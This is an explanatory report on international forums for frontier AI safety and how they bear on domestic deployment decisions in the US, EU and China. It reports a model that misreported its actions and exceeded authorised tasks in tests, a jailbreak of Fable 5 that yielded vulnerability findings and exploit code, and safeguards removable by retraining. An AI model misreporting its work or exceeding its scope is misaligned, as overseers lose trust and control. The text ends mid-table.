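# International forums for frontier AI safety and their influence on domestic deployment decisions

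## Deployment decisions and who takes them

Governments discuss the safety of advanced AI in treaty organisations, in UN bodies, at summits, through a network of state testing institutes and in a dialogue between the United States and China. Each is a forum in the broad sense of a standing or recurring arrangement in which states discuss or coordinate policy, whatever its legal form. Companies, rather than forums, release AI systems, under the law of the countries where they operate. Whether a forum of states can address a release decision that a company and its government regard as their own depends on the forum, and at least as much on the decision. "Release" covers several different acts, and different people have the power to stop one in Washington, Brussels and Beijing.

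Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that counted in 2023 would not count now. In 2026 the term covers models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and they have chosen different ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI statute of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26. The US federal government uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities instead of a compute threshold. Under the presidential order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models".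 Countries that wanted to discuss frontier releases would first have to agree on which releases count.

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls the American body "a bit player in the current AI debates" and the British one far larger and more powerful. Neither institute can forbid a release, and the British institute's power comes from its expertise and the access that developers grant it.

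### The kinds of deployment decision

A deployment decision is a decision to put an AI system into use, restrict its use or withdraw it. The main kinds differ in who gets the system, whether the developer can reverse the decision, and what happens in other countries.

| Decision | Who can use the system | Can the developer reverse it? | Effects abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and software agents | Yes, by stopping the work | Usually few, unless the system can reach the internet |
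| Limited release | Organisations that the developer selects | Yes, by ending their access | Wherever those organisations work |
| Public release of a hosted model | Anyone in the countries served | Yes for future use, no for what users have already done | Immediate |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | No | Immediate and permanent |
| Withdrawal | Nobody, or a smaller group | Yes, if the developer still holds the model | Foreign customers lose the service |

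Internal use looks like the most domestic entry in the table, and companies treat it as a decision with its own risks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Internal use can also have effects abroad. Rai (2026) mentions in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model accessed a database of the Australian health system.

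In a limited release, the developer chooses the users. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software, to about 200 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Often, though, a limited release is the first stage of a public one. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offered the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers "over the coming days". Any international discussion during the limited stage would have had to take place within those few days.

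The Mythos line also shows why the phrase "releasing a model" is too coarse. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic made a separate deployment decision for each. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 9 June 2026 it gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity, and put Fable 5, with strong safeguards, on general release. A foreign government that objected to "the model" would have to work out which of the two deployments it objected to.

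The weights of a hosted model (the trained parameters needed to run it) stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut off users and repair the safeguards after launch. Anthropic did both within three weeks in June. After researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time. These measures can't undo harm that users have already caused, but they mean that an objection raised a month after launch can still affect the deployment.

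A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights have been released. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a planned open-weight model for further safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*), and Aidan Clark, who led the project, said, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI published the weights the following month. The developer also loses control of safeguards, since anyone running the weights on their own machines can leave out the classifier. A US bill described in a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. It is hard to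 see how a company could do this for copies on other people's hard drives.

Withdrawal belongs on the list because it also affects other countries. Businesses build frontier models into their own products and internal tools, often through a programming interface that their customers never see. When a developer switches a model off, or a government forces it to, those businesses lose a component. A state may therefore object to another state's caution as well as its permissiveness.

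### The United States

In most cases, the developer decides whether to deploy a model. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) finds no single, comprehensive federal law on the development or deployment of AI, so the developer's own policy serves much of the purpose that a licence would serve in other industries. OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model at that level. The rating means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and judged the result. The rating did not block the release but required stronger safeguards, which OpenAI also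 chose.

Federal review of frontier models is voluntary for developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several departments sixty days to design a framework with three parts. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer may then choose together which partners get early access. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, wording broad enough to cover open weights.

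Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not made it public in September. This secrecy is a problem for foreign governments in particular, because one that was told a new American model had gone through federal testing would have learned very little about what the testing involved.

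On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is one page long. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

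Signatories of the White House AI accord commit to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses these controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, including an acknowledgement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

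The four layers give nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. If an auditor finds that the controls do not work, the finding goes to a committee of the company's own board, which could presumably hold a model back. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also has no formal enforcement mechanism; Trump called it "morally binding" (quoted in Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

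Sanger sees one advance over the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in July 2023, because the companies have now promised to let outside experts work inside their development teams and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. However, the passage on auditors, as The Western Journal reproduces it, commits a company only to collaborate with an independent auditor or evaluator on assessments. Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew at the time that voluntary pledges would not be enough, and that the case for federal action is now clearer. The signatories might answer that the accord at least makes a named board committee accountable. Both points can be true, but neither provides a foreign government with anywhere to take a complaint.

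Other parts of the federal government can act after a release has caused problems. That is too late to prevent the release, but it may well make companies more careful about the next one. According to Baker Botts, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a new interagency "Super Intelligence Force" is considering how existing liability law applies to them.

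State laws add disclosure duties. Legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills across 46 state legislatures by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's article, while the president has issued orders meant to limit what states can enact. The most important statute in force for frontier models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model, a report on that model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Few laws cover such use. The statute does not require developers to wait for permission to deploy, but foreign officials can read what developers publish under it, and that material may matter more abroad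 than the accord does. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

### The European Union and China

The European Union regulates the same companies by statute. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model's weights and report serious incidents.

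Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce those duties. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), and request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it (Article 93). A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The news report on the Lieu website fairly summarises these as powers to inspect models due for release in the bloc, restrict market access and fine providers. They are not a licensing system, because a developer may launch a model without the Commission's approval, although the Commission may intervene afterwards.

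These powers apply only to models on the EU market, so a model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory in California largely escapes them. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Commission could request a recall of their published weights. The provider could then remove the files from European platforms, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

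China checks generative AI services at an earlier stage. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A chatbot for the general public fits that description almost by definition. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of services that have completed filing. In practice, the procedure is close to a licensing requirement.

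The licence is narrow in scope, however. The technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 to guide the assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern the content of a model's answers, such as political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. An assessor working from that list would learn little about whether a model could attack a power grid. Article 2 of the Measures also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public, which excludes most internal use. The Measures contain no separate rule on publishing weights. When a Chinese developer posts weights that people abroad download and run, it is not obvious that anyone has provided a service to the mainland public.

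Diplomats who return from an international meeting convinced that a model release is dangerous would raise it with different organizations depending on their jurisdiction. In China, they would contact the internet regulator, preferably before the service launches. In the EU, they would contact the European Commission, which can act once the model is on the market. In the United States, they would probably contact the company first.

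### Two decisions from 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a company deciding alone. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but announced on 28 September that it had shelved it. Rai, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor had. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reports its work to the user, and that the bar is particularly high for models released to users.

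On 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers had waited a few weeks past the planned October launch.

The delay was more than a show of caution, because OpenAI held back a finished product while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 missed, measured the model against it, and decided when a successor had met it. It is not clear which US rule the company would have broken by going ahead with the October launch.

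The US government made the other decision. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

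National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. It describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls applied to the chips and tools behind AI but not to access to the models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

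The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), getting the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied but objected. It said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt essentially all new frontier releases. Anthropic is an interested party, but the letter gave no reasons, so there is little to check its account against. The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

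The suspension lasted a little over two weeks. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July with the new classifier in place. Bove (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that the partners can test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

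The word "approve" is surprising because the president had signed an order disclaiming any preclearance requirement ten days before the directive. Such approval is legally compatible with the order, since section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves the authority departments already hold under other laws, including export control. In practice, the United States has no licensing system for frontier models, but its government could take one off the world market in an evening and approve its return.

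Governments sometimes deflect concerns raised in a forum by calling a release the firm's private business. After the June 2026 order, Washington can't easily make that argument, at least about hosted models. The argument is stronger for open weights, partly because US export rules generally don't cover published information. The June order also came three days after launch, and open weights would already have been copied by then.

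The June decision also most affected people who had no say in it. It treated users differently by nationality, and customers in other countries lost a service because of a concern that the US government had not explained even to the developer. Anthropic's account mentions one foreign public body, UK AISI, which was among the testers Anthropic worked with on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The account describes no role for UK AISI in the suspension or the return.

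### The test case

A hypothetical example keeps the politics of real countries out of the question. A developer in state A has built a frontier model and announces that it will publish the weights on 1 June. In April it lets several outside testers try the model, including state B's AI institute. On 1 May the institute finds that a few days of cheap retraining remove the model's safeguards, and that the model can then find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs B's water and electricity networks, with little human guidance. The developer has read the finding and thinks it is overstated. State A's law requires no approval for the release, and A's government has decided not to intervene and regards the release as a matter for the developer and A alone. Both states belong to a forum that discusses AI safety. B has one month to use it, because from 1 June anyone in any country can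 download the weights, and neither the developer nor A will be able to recall the copies.

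## Treaty organisations, charters and bodies with neither

State B's options during its month depend partly on how the forum it shares with state A was created. A forum's founding instrument is the text that creates it, which may be a treaty, a UN resolution, a non-binding charter or a joint statement. The title of the text doesn't reliably indicate its legal effect. The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty, but the charter of the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their work, creates no legal obligations. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, whatever the parties call it. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that Bahrain had entered a binding agreement with Qatar by signing the minutes of a meeting. Bahrain's foreign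 minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude such an agreement, but the Court relied on the wording of the minutes.

### Four kinds of founding instrument

States found a treaty organisation by negotiating and signing a treaty and then, in most cases, ratifying it, which means confirming that they accept it after any approval their constitutions require. The treaty normally sets up organs, a secretariat and a budget. It also usually gives the organisation legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties separate from those of its members. The standard example dates from 1949, when the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could claim compensation in its own name for the murder of its mediator Count Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem the year before, even from a state that was not a UN member. An organisation with legal personality can also sign agreements,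 rent a building and employ inspectors. A body without it needs a member or another organisation to do these things on its behalf.

An existing organisation can also create a new body by resolution. Members don't have to ratify the resolution, because they accepted the procedure when they joined. The new body uses the parent's staff and legal personality. Its authority depends on which organ created it, so bodies created by UN resolution range from discussion meetings to courts. The General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to states. The Security Council can bind them, and in 1993 it used a resolution to create the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which could order governments to hand over suspects.

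Some bodies have a charter that their members never intended to be binding. Such a charter may closely resemble a treaty, with articles on membership, a plenary and a chair, but it needs no ratification and a member that ignores it breaks no law. Other forums have no charter and work through statements, practice and agreed guidelines. The G7, for example, has no constitution or headquarters, and whichever country holds the presidency that year organises the meetings. The AI summits and the network of AI institutes also have no charter.

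| | Treaty organisation | Body created by UN resolution | Body with a non-binding charter | Charter-free body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Usually its own | The UN's | None in international law, sometimes under one country's law | None |
| Secretariat | Permanent | UN staff | Small, often inside another organisation | None, or a rotating presidency |
| Membership | States that join the treaty | All UN members, or experts whom the UN appoints | Participants that existing members admit | Participants that existing members invite |
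| Decision rule | Depends on the treaty, may include voting | Depends on the resolution; the General Assembly itself can vote | Usually consensus | Consensus |
| Force of outputs | Binding if the treaty provides for it | Recommendations, unless the Security Council decides otherwise | Political commitments | Political commitments |
| Ratification | Normally | No | No | No |
| Time to set up | Years | Months to years | Months | Weeks to months |
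| Exit | Formal notice, often months ahead | A state can boycott the body but remains a UN member | Easy | A state stops attending |

In the table, "consensus" means that a group adopts a text when no participant formally objects. The entries describe usual practice, and most have exceptions.

These bodies differ greatly in how quickly they form and how easily members can leave. G20 leaders announced the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, and it first met that June. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the World Health Organization, a treaty body, and had to wait a year for the withdrawal to take effect. It could have left a group without a charter by skipping the next meeting. Easy exit also helps the group, because it gives governments less reason to refuse to join.

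### Obligation, precision and delegation

The four kinds of instrument describe how a forum begins but don't measure how much its rules constrain anyone. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, proposes three measures for this. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the states that accept it. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far states have authorised a third party to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules. All three are matters of degree, and a rule can score high on one and low on another.

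The EU's AI Act, which is the law of a treaty organisation, has a high degree of obligation, precision and delegation, because it binds providers, sets an exact compute threshold and gives enforcement to the European Commission. A summit declaration that AI should be safe has almost none of the three. Most international arrangements fall between these two, and Abbott and Snidal call them "soft law".

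A companion article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argues that states often choose soft law for good reasons, not merely because they failed to get something better. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has more serious consequences. But it takes longer to negotiate, and it has what the article calls sovereignty costs. A government gives up some freedom to decide for itself, and the loss is greatest when an outside body decides how the rule applies. Uncertainty strengthens the case for soft law, because a state that can't foresee what a rule will require of it will hesitate to make the rule binding.

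Frontier AI presents both difficulties. Few governments could confidently predict what a precise rule on open weights written today would prohibit in two years, and the states with the leading developers would bear most of the burden. Those states are therefore likely to prefer soft arrangements. Such arrangements may be of little use to B, because A can easily interpret its own vague, voluntary promise in its favour and nobody else has the authority to interpret it.

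### Organisations without a treaty

For a long time, scholars counted only formal international organisations. Many of them use the Correlates of War project's lists, which include only organisations with at least three member states, regular plenary meetings and a permanent secretariat with a headquarters. The lists cover the period since 1815 and contain a little over 500 organisations. They exclude the G7 because it has no permanent secretariat.

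Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal tried to fill this gap in *Organization without Delegation* (2013). They define an informal intergovernmental organisation by three features. Its members share an explicit expectation about its purpose, without having put it in a formal agreement. The members are states, and it is clear which states they are. They meet regularly but have no independent secretariat, headquarters or permanent staff. The first feature distinguishes such a body from a treaty organisation, and the regular meetings distinguish it from a one-off conference. The enlarged dataset that Vabulas and Snidal published in 2021 contains about 260 of these bodies, so informal organisations are roughly half as numerous as formal ones. (The two lists cover slightly different periods, so the ratio is only approximate.)

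Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose informal bodies to stay flexible, keep more control over sensitive information and avoid building a bureaucracy. In return, they give up firmer commitments and staff who can monitor those commitments. They expect informal bodies when a problem moves quickly or when members don't want outsiders to see their information, and both conditions apply to tests of unreleased models. Charles Roger, in *The Origins of Informality* (2020), puts more weight on domestic politics. Regulators and ministers like informal bodies partly because no legislature has to ratify them. Both accounts can be right, but they differ on what would have to change before governments gave an AI forum a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal's account implies that the problem would have to become more stable or the need for commitment more urgent, while Roger's implies that it might be enough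 for legislatures to become easier to persuade.

### Two awkward cases: the Financial Stability Board and ASEAN

The Financial Stability Board does not fit neatly into either list. It has a charter, a plenary that decides by consensus, and a secretariat in Basel hosted by the Bank for International Settlements. On a strict reading, that is too much structure for an informal organisation. But no treaty created it, and its charter states that the document is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations. In 2013 its members made it an association with legal personality under Swiss law, though its founding charter gives it none in international law.

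The Board nonetheless has a good deal of influence. Its charter commits members to implementing international financial standards and to having other members review how far they have done so. Every year the Board publishes a list of about thirty banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. In 2015 it agreed a standard requiring these banks to be able to absorb losses of at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets from 2019, and 18% from 2022, before taxpayers have to step in. The standard creates no international legal obligation, but it gained legal force when the US Federal Reserve, the EU and others wrote versions of it into their own law.

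Advocates of an AI equivalent like this precedent, and the Board does show that a body can do detailed technical work on powerful private companies without a treaty. But the precedent fits AI less well, because the Board's members already had regulators with legal power over banks, who could act on agreements reached in Basel by, for example, changing capital requirements. An American official returning from an AI meeting has, for most purposes, only a voluntary framework to work with.

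Five foreign ministers founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in August 1967 with the Bangkok Declaration, a short statement of aims that had no ratification clause and did not give the organisation legal personality. ASEAN worked from that declaration for about forty years. Its Charter, a treaty that all ten of its members at the time had to ratify, took effect in December 2008 and gave it legal personality.

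ASEAN's members used the forum to negotiate binding treaties for decades before its charter took effect in 2008. In 1976 they signed a treaty of amity and agreed to set up a central secretariat. They agreed on tariff cuts for a free trade area in 1992 and on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1995.

The Charter gave ASEAN little power over its member states. Decisions still rest on consultation and consensus, and the norm of non-interference remained. In 2006, a panel of senior figures had proposed putting some decisions to a vote and allowing the suspension of members in serious breach, but the governments left both proposals out of the Charter. Serious breaches instead go to the leaders' summit, which includes the member in breach.

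A charter does not necessarily give a forum binding power. The forum has that power only if a specific clause grants it. Few clauses in a founding instrument do so; most cover representation and funding.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest AI forum is also the most formal in design. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

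The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The United States, where most of the developers in the previous section are based, did not sign. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. By November China counted 38 founding members.

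WAICO's stated functions do not include testing frontier models or reviewing deployments, although its objectives include safe and trustworthy AI. The RCC, a communications body of mainly post-Soviet states, lists the functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem. The office of Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko gave the same list. Grigorenko added that membership would help promote Russian AI products in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

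Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the Russian foreign ministry has published the agreement itself. The official and press accounts from Beijing and Moscow named here give the organisation's purposes and seat, but none describes its organs, its voting rule, any power to bind members or any clause on sovereignty. Interfax and the RCC mention the principles of the UN Charter, which include the sovereign equality of states. This suggests something about the drafters' outlook but doesn't show that the agreement contains a particular clause. Whether a majority in Shanghai could ever outvote a dissenting member depends on the articles of the agreement, and can't be determined from these accounts.

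Ratification has only begun. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence decision. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that three days later foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to approve the agreement and described the organisation as still under preparation. He also said its work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the Global South.

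Russia accepted the agreement by government decree later that month. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that the decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify China, because China is the depositary, the state that collects the members' acceptances. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 both as the date when the agreement takes effect and as the date when the Russian decree does. The second is more plausible, because treaties with dozens of signatories normally wait for a set number of ratifications, and the first had come less than three weeks before. WAICO has a founding treaty but is not yet in operation.

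### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 (in its Russian version, the UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025)) founded the UN's two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution carries out a decision the Assembly made eleven months earlier in the Pact for the Future, a broad programme of UN reform. Neither body needed ratification or has legal personality separate from the UN's.

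The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country. Their main task is an annual report that assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording similar to that used for the UN's climate panel. The experts can therefore write that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, but can't recommend that a particular country stop a particular developer.

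The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and other interested parties, held first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. It is the only AI forum that every UN member can attend. The panel presents its report there, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary at the end. The Dialogue and the panel deal only with non-military uses of AI.

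Unlike most forums, these bodies can be created by a General Assembly vote, so one powerful state cannot block them. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, objecting that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The panel may still write about American models, but the vote did not require the United States to give the experts access to those models or to read the panel's work.

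### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a treaty organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) calls it the first legally binding global treaty on AI. The treaty is global in the sense that countries outside Europe may join. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and other countries outside Europe have signed since.

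States commit to the convention's terms by formally accepting it, not by signing it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have accepted it. For the EU, formal acceptance is called conclusion. The European Commission proposed it nine months after the EU signed, and its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) accompanied the proposal.

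The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024) places legal obligations on its parties, but most are general: to ensure transparency and oversight, to provide remedies, and to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On Abbott and Snidal's measures, the convention is high on obligation, low on precision and lower still on delegation. A Conference of the Parties meets to discuss how the convention is working, and each party reports to it within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The convention creates no court or inspectorate, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

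Several of the convention's limits bear directly on frontier AI. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". It need not cover activities that protect its national security interests. It also need not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exceptions allowed states with very different systems to sign, but they also exclude much of what worries people who test frontier models.

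### What B could do in each kind of forum

Suppose first that A and B belong to a body without a charter, such as the G7. B's minister could telephone the country that holds the presidency on 2 May and have officials from every member on a call within days, faster than any other type of body could respond. B could share its institute's finding on any confidentiality terms it chose. A could decline to discuss the finding, and B would have no rule to cite, though A might find silence embarrassing in front of governments it meets every few weeks. If A blocked a joint statement, B and any members that agreed with it could publish one under their own names.

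In a body with a non-binding charter, B might have a text to cite. If members of an AI version of the Financial Stability Board had endorsed a standard that developers should test, before publishing a model's weights, whether retraining removes its safeguards, B could ask A why the developer's release did not meet it. A would have broken a political commitment but no law. A peer review would be the proper way to examine the matter, but it would take months and finish long after the weights had spread. The review could influence A's next decision, particularly if A had regulators able to act on it.

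The UN bodies work to an annual calendar, which is too slow for a dispute that lasts from 1 May to 1 June. B could send its finding to the scientific panel, but panel members do not take instructions from governments and would want to check the evidence before writing about it. If the Dialogue met in July, B could raise the release there in front of nearly every government in the world, but a month too late to prevent it. B could also write to the Security Council, which can bind A, but any of the five permanent members, possibly including A, could veto a binding resolution.

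Once WAICO is running, B could appeal to its objective of safe AI, and A could reply that publishing weights contributes to the open-source ecosystem that the organisation exists to support. Which of them had the better case, and whether anyone could decide between them, would depend on the agreement's articles on organs and voting.

If both states were parties to the Council of Europe convention and it was in force between them, B could point to legal duties. Parties must share relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and an attack on water supplies would plausibly qualify. Each party must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. But that duty concerns uses that the party itself considers incompatible with these principles, so A could conclude that no ban was needed. A could also argue that the model is in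 development until 1 June and that the convention does not require A to act before then. B would answer that publication makes the system available, and that a duty to manage risks is worthless if it begins only when the files are online. B's reading is more sensible, but the convention gives no judge the power to impose it on A within the month.

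## Summits, the institute network and the US–China dialogue

Since 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI mainly through a series of summits, a network of AI institutes, and a dialogue between the United States and China. These forums have no charter, and the work of each depends almost entirely on what its leading members want from it in a given year. None has yet taken a position on whether a developer should release a particular model.

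### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused narrowly on the risks of frontier AI, and the guest list was short, though it included both the United States and China. Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Official name | Main text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
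| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration, and a longer ministerial statement | 10 countries and the EU for the first, 27 and the EU for the second |
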